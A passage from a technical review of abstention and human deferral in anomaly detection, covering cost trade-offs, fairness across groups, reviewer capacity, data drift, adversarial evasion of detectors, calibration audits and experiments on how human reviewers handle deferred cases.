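These break-even prices conflict with the saving that Singh and colleagues report. At a review cost of 0.5, they report a cost of 0.313 per case for the cost-controlled version, 38.6% below the 0.510 they give for the single threshold. But a detector that never defers costs 0.340 according to their table, whatever the price of a review, so 0.313 is a saving of only 8% over never deferring. If the cost-controlled version still defers 71.9% of cases, it costs 0.381, which is 12% more than never deferring. A rule that deferred fewer cases as reviews became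 more expensive could reach 0.313, but the published formula defers every case whose set does not contain exactly one label, regardless of price.

Singh and colleagues also report that the break-even price rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rises from 5 to 50. With a false alarm costing 1, no review can be worth more than 1, because the operator could flag the case without one and lose at most 1. The 4.35 figure is possible only if review is compared with a threshold that performs worse than flagging those cases automatically.

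For the trucks, they report a 65.3% cut in expected breakdown costs. Labelling every truck normal would cost an average of 0.17 per truck, and so would reviewing 34.1% of trucks at 0.5 each. Even if the single threshold did no better than labelling every truck normal, the cut would save 0.11 per truck, which would cover the reviews only if each cost less than about 0.33.

Singh and colleagues also report inconsistent results for isotonic regression, a calibration method that maps raw probabilities through a rising step function. They write that it lowered abstention on random forests by 6.8 percentage points, but their table shows a rise from 26.2% to 41.3%, and increases for the other two model families too. The increases are plausible because a step function gives many inputs the same score, and a threshold cannot separate tied inputs. Platt scaling, the other calibration method, preserves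 the order of the scores and hardly changed abstention. An operator who sets thresholds by rank therefore has little reason to expect isotonic regression to reduce the number of reviews.

### Unequal effects on groups

Covering each class separately still leaves differences between groups of people or kinds of anomaly within a class. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined five datasets of images and text on which models rely on misleading cues. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and fail on patients without one, including those not yet diagnosed.

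Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets.

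Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose that margins in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1. Accuracy on the remaining cases then rises to 98% in a group where the model is right 90% of the time, but falls to 32% in a group where it is right 40% of the time, because most of its confident answers in that group are wrong.

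The proposed remedy is to make accuracy similar across groups before adding abstention. Models trained this way became more accurate on every group as they abstained more, but the training data must include each example's group. The accuracy figures cover only the cases that the model labelled. If a good reviewer handles most of a group's cases, decisions for that group could be accurate overall even if the model performs badly on the rest.

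Later work looks at who gets deferred. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstention based on confidence falls unevenly on small subgroups, and proposes deciding their cases by consistency with the larger groups they belong to. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues consider loan applicants from groups with incomplete credit histories. A model is less certain about them, so more of them go to manual review, where they wait longer and depend on an individual loan officer's judgement. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the same threshold applies to everyone. They consider it legally safer to show the officer the prediction with a warning, though they are unsure whether warnings improve decisions. Their argument relies on earlier research and hypothetical cases,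 not new measurements.

Deferral rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models of pupils' learning that abstained on 20% of predictions. Abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category but rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to how hard each group is to predict and does not treat it as unfair. An operator who wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each group.

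Abstention can also reduce disparities if the rule takes fairness into account. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) presents a method that also rejects predictions that look unfair. On records of reoffending in Wisconsin, it narrowed the differences between demographic groups in false negative and false positive rates. These differences shrank further when the method treated as unfair every prediction that fitted a general pattern of discrimination.

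### Simulated reviewers with limited time

High deferral rates use up reviewers' time. A reviewer who takes six minutes per case can keep up with about 26 incoming cases an hour if the detector defers 38.3% of them, and about 14 if it defers 71.9%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) said that research on learning to defer had overlooked reviewers' limited capacity. If one fraud analyst is better than the others at everything, the methods of the time would send that analyst every case, even though the analyst's time is best spent on the hardest ones.

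*FiFAR* (2023) provides a fraud dataset with simulated experts and a simple baseline. The baseline declines the 5% of cases with the highest scores and assigns the next highest to experts at random until their capacity runs out. It accepts the rest, so capacity determines the lower threshold.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) choose an expert for each case. They used a million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, based on real applications. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these equally among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The researchers simulated each analyst's decision by flipping the true label with a probability that depended on the application's features and the first model's score.

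The DeCCaF method learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right on a given case. It needs only one analyst's decision per case. A solver then searches for the assignment of cases with the highest expected number of correct decisions, weighted by cost, that stays within everyone's workload limit.

In one typical scenario, the average cost of errors per 100 flagged applications was 4.6 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.6 with an older method of learning to defer, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% over six scenarios, which is close to the gap between DeCCaF and the older method. DeCCaF clearly beat random assignment in five scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms had the lowest cost and the first model flagged fewer applications, it did better in only 14 of 25 trials, and its estimates of whether an analyst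 would be right were worse than chance.

These results compare ways of assigning cases but cannot show whether analysts are worth having. Alves and colleagues assumed they were by generating only analysts whose decisions cost less on average than rejecting every flagged application.

### When deferred cases expire

In the fraud experiments above, every deferred case receives a decision. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when reviewers run out of time on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst reviews the payment in time, it goes through and the bank cannot reverse it.

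The simulation compared two rules. One uses a fixed abstention band and automatically blocks the highest-scoring payments. The other never blocks automatically but raises its lower threshold as the queue grows. Without intervention, 78.5% of the stolen money was lost.

| Analysts | Rule | Held payments that expired | Stolen money stopped before payment | Stolen money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Fixed band | 2% | 56.5% | 12.1% |
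| 6 | Threshold rises with queue | about 1% | 51.6% | 22.1% |
| 3 | Fixed band | 77% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| 3 | Threshold rises with queue | 12% | 40.2% | 31.4% |

The money that was neither stopped nor lost was held or recovered further down the chain of accounts. Halving the team removed the fixed band's advantage. A trial with four analysts suggested the other rule was better at that size, but ten further simulations did not confirm this using a test fixed in advance.

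The analysts' schedule mattered as much as their number. When the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the payments held by the fixed band expired. Scheduling the same total hours to match when payments arrived cut this to 2%.

An expired case counts as normal, whatever the detector's score. Conformal limits on misses assume that reviewers catch every deferred anomaly, so they do not cover anomalies missed because a case expired. In the simulation, analysts stop about 61% of the frauds they examine. If 77% of held payments expire, with the same rate for fraudulent and legitimate ones, analysts stop only about 14% of the frauds sent for review.

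### Scoring the detector and reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a framework called READY that treats human review as part of the system under test. If the machine handles a share c of cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the remainder right, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers choose the confidence threshold on one half of the data and test it on the other. A system qualifies only if a 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability meets the target.

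The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. The task has four possible verdicts and is not an anomaly detection problem. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to reviewers, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

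Coarse confidence scores can leave no useful threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence scores and qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases for review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that reviewers get 90% of deferred cases right, which capped every system's reliability at 90%. They also calculated that, to qualify, Sonnet 5 needs reviewers who are right on at least 67.7% of its deferred cases, and GPT-5.4 needs 80.5%. An operator can check whether real reviewers reach those figures, preferably on deferred cases, which may be harder than average.

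For anomaly detection, the formula has to apply separately to anomalies and normal inputs. In the worked example with a band from 1.0 to 2.33, the detector misses 23 anomalies and defers another 229. Reviewers who overlook 10% of the deferred anomalies would miss 23 more, doubling the total.

### What simulated reviewers cannot show

In all these studies, the reviewers' accuracy is an assumption. Zeimarani and colleagues had no public source for their analysts' speed or accuracy, and state that their staffing results depend on both. Their simulated analysts work at the same speed and accuracy however long the queue is, and Singh and colleagues list fatigue among the factors their cost model omits. A simulation with fixed error rates also cannot show whether people will trust the detector too much, or stop looking carefully because most deferred cases are normal.

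The simulated analysts in Alves and colleagues' experiment make errors that depend on the same features the system receives, so the system can learn to predict those errors. A real analyst also draws on outside knowledge, which makes their errors harder to predict from the recorded data.

Simulations also provide the true label of every case. In practice, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out, a shop may learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through. Nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was legitimate, so the operator cannot count an analyst's false alarms the way it counts misses.

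Alves and colleagues warn that a system like theirs, which assigns cases by skill, may give the hardest cases to the best analyst and so lower that analyst's measured accuracy. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data on how each analyst's decisions change over time.

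## Tests on new, drifting and hostile data

An abstention band catches a new kind of anomaly only if the anomaly scores high enough to reach the band. It may score too low, because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 anomalies in the worked example are of a new kind that the detector cannot distinguish from normal inputs, so their scores also follow N(0,1). With the deferral band from 1.0 to 2.33, the detector labels 168 of the 200 normal, defers 30 and flags 2. Total misses rise from 23 to 186, but the reviewers see nothing unusual because the number of deferred cases falls only from about 14,960 to 14,940.

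### Testing confidence and distance

A common remedy is to add novelty rejection, based on an input's distance from the training data. Applied to every input, it would defer most genuine anomalies. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* avoids this by flagging anomalous logons first and then measuring their distance from known kinds of attack. Its framework has four steps:

1. An unsupervised detector scores each logon against the user's past behaviour. If the score is below a review threshold and no expert-written rule matches, the system takes no action.
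2. A classifier assigns each flagged logon to a known threat category, or to "expected" if it resembles alerts that experts have dismissed before.
3. The confidence test requires the category's calibrated probability to reach a threshold. The security team sets the threshold so that, for example, 90% of accepted labels are right.
4. The distance test compares the logon with the nearest training examples of its category. The average distance must be no greater than it is for 95% of held-out examples.

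A logon that passes both tests triggers the response for its category. If a logon fails either test, the system assigns it no category, takes a default protective action, and adds it to the experts' queue as a possible new category. The protective action needs a person's approval unless the anomaly score is very high. The framework treats the two failures alike, but experts would benefit from knowing which test the logon failed, because low confidence suggests a case between known categories, while a large distance suggests something new.

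Theory supports using both kinds of evidence. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases in which Chow's rule accepts every input that the best rule would reject, and other cases in which it does the reverse. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that the best rule adds two scores, the classifier's expected error on the input and a multiple of the ratio

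probability of the input among unfamiliar data / probability of the input among familiar data

A sum can reject an input that barely passes each test. But the ratio requires a model of the unfamiliar data, which nobody has for unforeseen attacks. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) avoids separating types of unfamiliar data by comparing inputs the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, whatever the cause.

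### The logon framework on real and synthetic attacks

The framework's developers tested a reduced version on logon records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks staged by a red team. They scored 13,102 user-days (one user's logons on one day), 60 of which contained red-team activity. At about ten alerts a day, the detector flagged seven of the 60. The classifier, trained on synthetic attacks, labelled six of those seven "expected" and rejected one. A simple rule that counted the new computers each user had logged on to ranked the red-team days slightly better than the detector did.

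The developers also removed one category of synthetic attack at a time from training, then gave the classifier 40 attacks from that category as if the detector had flagged them all.

| Attack missing from training | Rejected, confidence test alone | Rejected, both tests | Labelled "expected", both tests | Labelled as another attack, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (many failed logons) | 25% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
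| Use of stolen credentials | 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Reconnaissance | 10% | 93% | 8% | 0% |
| Low-and-slow access | 0% | 3% | 83% | 15% |
| Misconfiguration | 3% | 20% | 18% | 63% |

The distance test contributed the most, but it was reliable only for reconnaissance, in which one user suddenly contacts dozens of new computers. The confidence test added little because the classifier, when trained on all five categories, met the 90% precision target at any level of confidence, so the thresholds for the attack categories were set to zero. A threshold tuned on known attacks may therefore give no protection against unknown ones.

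The most harmful error is labeling an attack "expected", because that closes the case. Low-and-slow access, a few logons spread out to avoid attention, got that label 83% of the time. In a separate run that included the detector, only 1% of these attacks were flagged, though that run had more attacks per day than the alert budget allowed.

### Malware that changes over time

Malware detection has longer records of how abstention works on changing data. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of change. The features of apps may become more or less common, the share of malware may change, or the same features may come to mean something different, as when new malware looks just like a harmless app. Only the last is strictly concept drift, although security researchers often use the term for all three. *Concept drift mitigation through community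 and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that drift of this last kind can make the decision boundary wrong without changing the distribution of the data.

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed detecting drift with the statistics of conformal prediction, and Barbero and colleagues developed a successor, Transcendent. After the classifier labels an app, Transcendent calculates the label's credibility, which is the share of earlier examples in that class that fit the class no better than the new app does. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent quarantines the app for an expert. Conformal prediction assumes that examples are exchangeable, and Transcendent uses low credibility as a sign that this assumption has failed.

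Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on one year of Android apps and tested it on the next four. Without rejection, its average F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on the version. On the apps kept by Transcendent, their rejection method, it was between 0.76 and 0.95. Rejecting apps with thresholds on the classifier's probabilities gave an average F1 of only 0.39 to 0.53.

F1 on the rejected apps was zero or close to it. A score of zero shows that the classifier would have missed all the malware among them, but F1 ignores harmless apps that the classifier labels correctly. The score alone therefore doesn't support the conclusion Barbero and colleagues draw for two versions, that the classifier would have mislabelled every rejected app.

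Later experiments gave more mixed results. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a malware detector by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct labels and penalises wrong ones. On apps from 2022 and 2023, its average F1 rose from 61% without rejections to 64% with 100 rejections a month and 75% with 400. On older apps, 200 rejections a month raised it by only three or four percentage points.

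*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* tested DRMD and nine other classifiers on Android apps over the 30 months ending in December 2024. Every month, the researchers retrained each classifier on 400 newly labelled apps and reset the abstention threshold to the level that would have produced an average of 400 referrals a month over the previous six months. F1 still fell for every classifier, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month.

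The table shows averages for five of the 16 combinations of classifier and uncertainty score. The planned referral rate was 11.7%. The last column gives the chance that a wrong label ranks as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Classifier and score | F1, all apps | F1, kept apps | Share referred | Errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | Ranking of errors, first to last six months |
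|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCC, confidence | 39.1% | 25.8% | 10.2% | 27% | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| HCC, distance from training examples | 39.1% | 43.2% | 16.2% | 17% | 0.62 to 0.48 |
| DeepDrebin, confidence | 38.5% | 31.1% | 9.9% | 30% | 0.72 to 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% | 11.4% | 27% | 0.71 to 0.61 |
| DRMD, confidence | 43.5% | 43.6% | 10.3% | 31% | 0.74 to 0.62 |

The two HCC rows use the same predictions, so they compare a confidence test directly with a distance test. The confidence score found more errors, but it also withheld many correct malware detections, which lowered F1 on the kept apps. The distance score raised F1 on the kept apps but found fewer errors, and by the end it ranked them slightly worse than chance. Experts might still identify the withheld malware, so F1 on the kept apps does not measure the whole system.

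No method placed more than about 31% of the errors among the 400 most uncertain apps, so a review queue of that size would miss most errors. A distance test cannot catch malware that closely resembles ordinary apps. For another classifier, CADE, the 1% of apps closest to the typical training examples of their predicted class had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the average for all apps.

Transcendent improved F1 on the kept apps by six to seven points, but performance declined about as fast as without it. The decline was specific to this dataset, since F1 fell slowly, stayed flat or rose when five of the methods were tested on three older ones. In one of these tests, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, but its confidence score got worse at ranking errors, with the ranking measure falling from 0.76 to 0.46.

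### What the abstention rate reveals

With fixed thresholds, a rising abstention rate can warn of a distribution shift before anyone labels the new data. Barbero and colleagues calibrated Transcendent to reject about 20 apps a day, but rejections rose each year and averaged 26 a day. They treat the increase as a sign that the classifier is deteriorating.

However, the abstention rate does not show what has changed. If the scores of all normal inputs in the worked example rise by half a standard deviation, the abstention rate rises from 15% to 27% and false alarms rise from 980 to about 3,300, but the detector misses no more anomalies. A seasonal change in customers' behaviour could have this effect.

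A steady referral rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The new kind of anomaly at the start of this section increased misses eightfold without increasing referrals. The rate may also hold steady because the threshold is reset as the data change. In the 30-month malware test, resetting the threshold every month kept most referral rates near or below the planned level while F1 fell. The number of new apps dropped from about 5,600 a month to 1,700, so a threshold based on busier months tended to refer too few. With HCC, referrals rose further above the planned level under the distance score but not under the confidence score, although the predictions were identical.

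Drift can also affect too few inputs to be easily noticed. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a company network in which 1,357 of 42,875 sampled traffic flows, or 3.2%, had shifted from one month to the next. Deferring all of them would raise the abstention rate by at most about three percentage points, which ordinary variation could hide.

Checking a random sample of the inputs labelled normal gives more direct evidence. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 has about a 24% chance of containing a miss before the new kind of anomaly appears and about an 89% chance afterwards. One sample can't prove that the detector has changed, but regular samples would soon show more misses.

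### Attackers who know about the band

Some drift in security data is deliberate. An attacker may alter an input until the detector confidently labels it normal, so that no reviewer sees it. Limits on misses that are computed from a calibration set do not cover such attacks, because inputs designed to evade the detector are not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

An attacker can also overload the reviewers with borderline inputs. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example can handle their usual 14,960 cases and an attacker doubles the queue. If they choose cases at random, about half of the 229 deferred anomalies go unreviewed. If unreviewed cases count as normal, as they do on Pix, total misses rise from 23 to about 140.

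Automatic checks can handle borderline cases without taking up a reviewer's time. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a website could ask the owner of a possibly fake account to solve a CAPTCHA, and require proof of identity only when the classifier is confident that the account is fake. An attacker would still have to make some effort to pass the CAPTCHA.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) combines attack detection with abstention by adding a second model, the verifier, to an image classifier. The classifier chooses a label, and the verifier estimates that label's probability. If the estimate is too low, the system rejects the image. The verifier learns from images manipulated to fool both models, and its thresholds reject about 5% of ordinary images.

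The researchers tested the system against attacks designed with knowledge of the rejection rule. Among manipulated images that fooled the classifier, 51% to 57% also got past the verifier, depending on the dataset. Four older detectors did substantially worse under the same kind of attack. But these attacks limited the change to each pixel, as in the verifier's training. When the attack limited the total change to the image instead, about 95% got through on two datasets and 38% on the third. Because attackers choose how to alter an input, the 95% figure is the safer guide for those two datasets.

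### Operators who feign uncertainty

The operator may also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its model report low confidence for that group, then sends the applicants into a slow and demanding review that many will abandon. Regulators see few refusals, and the lender can say it was being cautious.

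In a demonstration, Rabanser and colleagues trained a loan model to be uncertain about applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. For this group, the training target gave the correct outcome a probability of only 60%. The model's accuracy stayed at about 94% for the group and about 92% overall, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change.

The manipulation does affect calibration, because the model's confidence for this group is now far below its accuracy. The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, uses this in three steps:

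1. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to one model, so it cannot substitute another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes. The lender runs the model on them and gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the results came from that model without revealing how the model works.
3. The protocol groups predictions by confidence and checks that average confidence and accuracy are close in every group. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

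The proof that the model produced the results must be paired with the calibration check, because a manipulated model can run exactly as built and so pass the proof. In the loan experiment, confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points in the targeted confidence range.

The audit took about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model and about 333 seconds per image for a large model that estimates age from faces. At those speeds, auditing 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes for the loan model and nearly four days for the face model.

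An audit can reveal the manipulation only if its data include enough people from the affected group. The targeted applicants made up about 2% of the loan data, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 22 of them. Rabanser and colleagues caution that poor calibration can arise by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate further but does not prove intent.

A model that passes the audit can still cause the unequal waits that Sargeant and colleagues describe, because a well-calibrated model can be less confident about some groups than others. The audit also does not examine how the lender sets its abstention threshold or what happens in the review queue. If an anomaly detector's scores are not probabilities, the operator would first have to convert them into calibrated probabilities, which requires labelled anomalies.

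## Experiments with the people who receive deferred cases

Researchers usually evaluate abstention by combining a model's labels with decisions that experts made separately. This assumes that experts judge deferred cases as they would if no AI were involved.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. The cause could be one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. The clinicians judged how likely each condition was and chose treatments.

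The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. Three of the six cases had at least one withheld score.

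The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions that the model got wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% is automation bias. Withholding those predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but left the extra missed conditions. For the conditions that the model got right, accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% among clinicians who saw every score, and 83% among those who saw only some. Abstaining on some conditions did not stop clinicians from using the predictions they saw.

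When a condition was present, a wrong score rated it "unlikely". Withholding that score should have brought missed conditions back down to 31%, but they stayed at 42%. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean "unlikely" as well, even though every clinician in that group had first answered a test question confirming that a deferral expressed no opinion. They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Conditions with a visible score may have drawn attention away from the others.

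The evidence that missed conditions rose has some weaknesses. The preregistered main outcome was diagnosis, not treatment. On diagnosis, withholding wrong predictions restored accuracy to 62%, compared with 63% without AI, and the rise in missed conditions from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. In that comparison, withholding predictions reduced unnecessary treatment and left missed conditions about the same.

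Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The clinicians who had used one were also older and included more men and more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of these factors. Jabbour and colleagues add that an online survey lacks the pressure of a hospital, and that more training might have prevented some errors.

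### Which message helps

An anomaly detector usually gives one score per input, so a reviewer sees either that score or nothing. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this simpler case in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people to judge whether each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80, and by design its own prediction was right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The two approximate figures below follow from the averages the researchers report.

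| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling participants only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants expected these photographs to be difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long participants looked at them.

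Showing the prediction without the deferral notice lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs that the model got wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it got right. Their accuracy on the photographs the model got wrong was 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so seeing a correct prediction could improve their accuracy less.

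The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it does not show whether the deferral notice made people more likely to overlook an animal. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that the messages would have the same effects in other settings. Two specialists who knew the Serengeti photographs also did better with the deferral notice, but the other messages affected them differently.

The participants' low accuracy matters as much as the differences between messages. Individual volunteers had labelled photographs from the same collection correctly about 96% of the time, whereas participants were correct on about 60% of the deferred ones. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the model got wrong. Even so, an expert's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor estimate of their accuracy on deferred ones.

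Abstention can also change how people treat the advice an AI does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, those who had seen the AI abstain switched to its recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the others. Among the remaining participants, the corresponding rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

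All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. But a detector's alarms are sometimes false, and if experts trust them more because the detector abstains on other cases, they may accept more false alarms.

### How many anomalies reviewers can afford to miss

In the worked example, the single threshold at 1.5 misses 67 anomalies, while the band from 1.0 to 2.33 misses 23 and defers another 229. If reviewers miss a share e of the deferred anomalies, the total is

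23 + 229 × e

This exceeds 67 when e is above 44/229, or about 19%. The table includes the two rates at which the clinicians left conditions untreated, to illustrate what happens when reviewers face difficult cases.

| Reviewers' miss rate | Missed by reviewers | Total misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23 |
| 10% | 23 | 46 |
| 19% | 44 | 67 |
| 31% (clinicians without AI) | 71 | 94 |
| 42% (prediction withheld) | 96 | 119 |

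The difference between the last two rows is 25 anomalies, more than the detector misses by itself.

False alarms can still fall while misses rise. The single threshold raises 6,614 false alarms, and the band raises 980 automatically. Reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of the 14,731 normal inputs in the queue add about 740, for a total of about 1,720. They would have to flag more than 38% of those inputs before the total exceeded the single threshold's. An operator who tracks only false alarms, or the total number of errors, could conclude that deferral is working when it is letting more anomalies through.

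The 19% limit applies if alarms from the single threshold lead to action without review. If people check all 7,547 of those alarms and dismiss 10% of the genuine ones, that system misses 160 anomalies in total. With the same reviewers and automatic alarms above 2.33, the band misses 46.

### Rare anomalies and long queues

In this queue, 1.5% of the cases are anomalies, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

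*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses, possibly because its task was easy.

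In a recent experiment on deferral, people showed the opposite pattern and did worse on the common class, whichever class that was. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first confirmed that models tend to defer more of the rare class. Three methods that deferred about 10% of a set of chest X-rays deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. In the experiment that followed, 226 people were asked to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Their accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% when smooth galaxies made up half the images, 62% when they made up 90%, and 79% when they made up 10%.

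Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, those with a lopsided set were more often wrong when they switched, as if they felt a different answer was due.

Feedback may explain the conflict. Participants in the galaxy experiment never learned whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "absent" was larger when people learned the result after every trial. They also describe classification experiments in which people without feedback broadened the rare category. Reviewers who are repeatedly told that cases were normal may therefore start to miss anomalies, and those who never learn the outcomes may raise too many false alarms.

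Reviewers can cross the 19% limit just by requiring more evidence before they flag an input. Suppose a reviewer's impressions of normal inputs and anomalies follow two bell curves with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between the centres, the reviewer misses 10.6% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10.6% of normal inputs. Raising the cut-off by 0.7 standard deviations changes these rates to 29% and 2.6%. In the worked example, the reviewers' misses rise from 24 to 67 and their false alarms fall from about 1,560 to 380.

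Whether that shift is a mistake depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best cut-off for this queue is about 0.74 standard deviations above the midpoint, almost where the reviewer ended up. But the band from 1.0 to 2.33 suits an operator for whom a miss is about 400 times as bad. That operator's best cut-off is about 0.74 standard deviations below the midpoint, so reviewers need instructions to flag cases even on weak evidence.

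There is less evidence on fatigue. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment did not fall over the 150 images, but the researchers had chosen that number to avoid tiring people. The mammogram study cited by Mou and colleagues found that radiologists' false positive rate rose during the morning.

None of these experiments varied the number of cases waiting for review. The closest evidence comes from work cited by Wolczynski and colleagues. In research on clinical software, large numbers of recommendations led staff to accept a smaller share of them. In a study of radiologists in three hospital departments, two departments stopped using the AI's output because weighing it against their own judgement took too much effort. Neither result shows how many anomalies a reviewer with a long queue will miss.

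### Designing the review

The camera-trap results support telling reviewers that the detector deferred but hiding its prediction. The worked example gives another reason to hide it, because the chance that a deferred input is an anomaly never exceeds about 11%. Showing the more likely label would therefore mean showing "normal" for every case in the queue, including all 229 anomalies. The clinicians' results suggest that the deferral notice should also make clear that deferral is not evidence that a case is normal. An operator who wants reviewers to see the score can ask for their own judgement first, as Wolczynski and colleagues did, and then record whether the score changed it.

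Reviewing the 14,960 deferred cases takes about 250 hours at one minute each and nearly 1,250 hours at five minutes each. A narrower band defers fewer cases, which leaves more time for each. Bondi and colleagues chose a band that deferred 1% of photographs and estimated that it would cut a month's work from 302 hours to about three.

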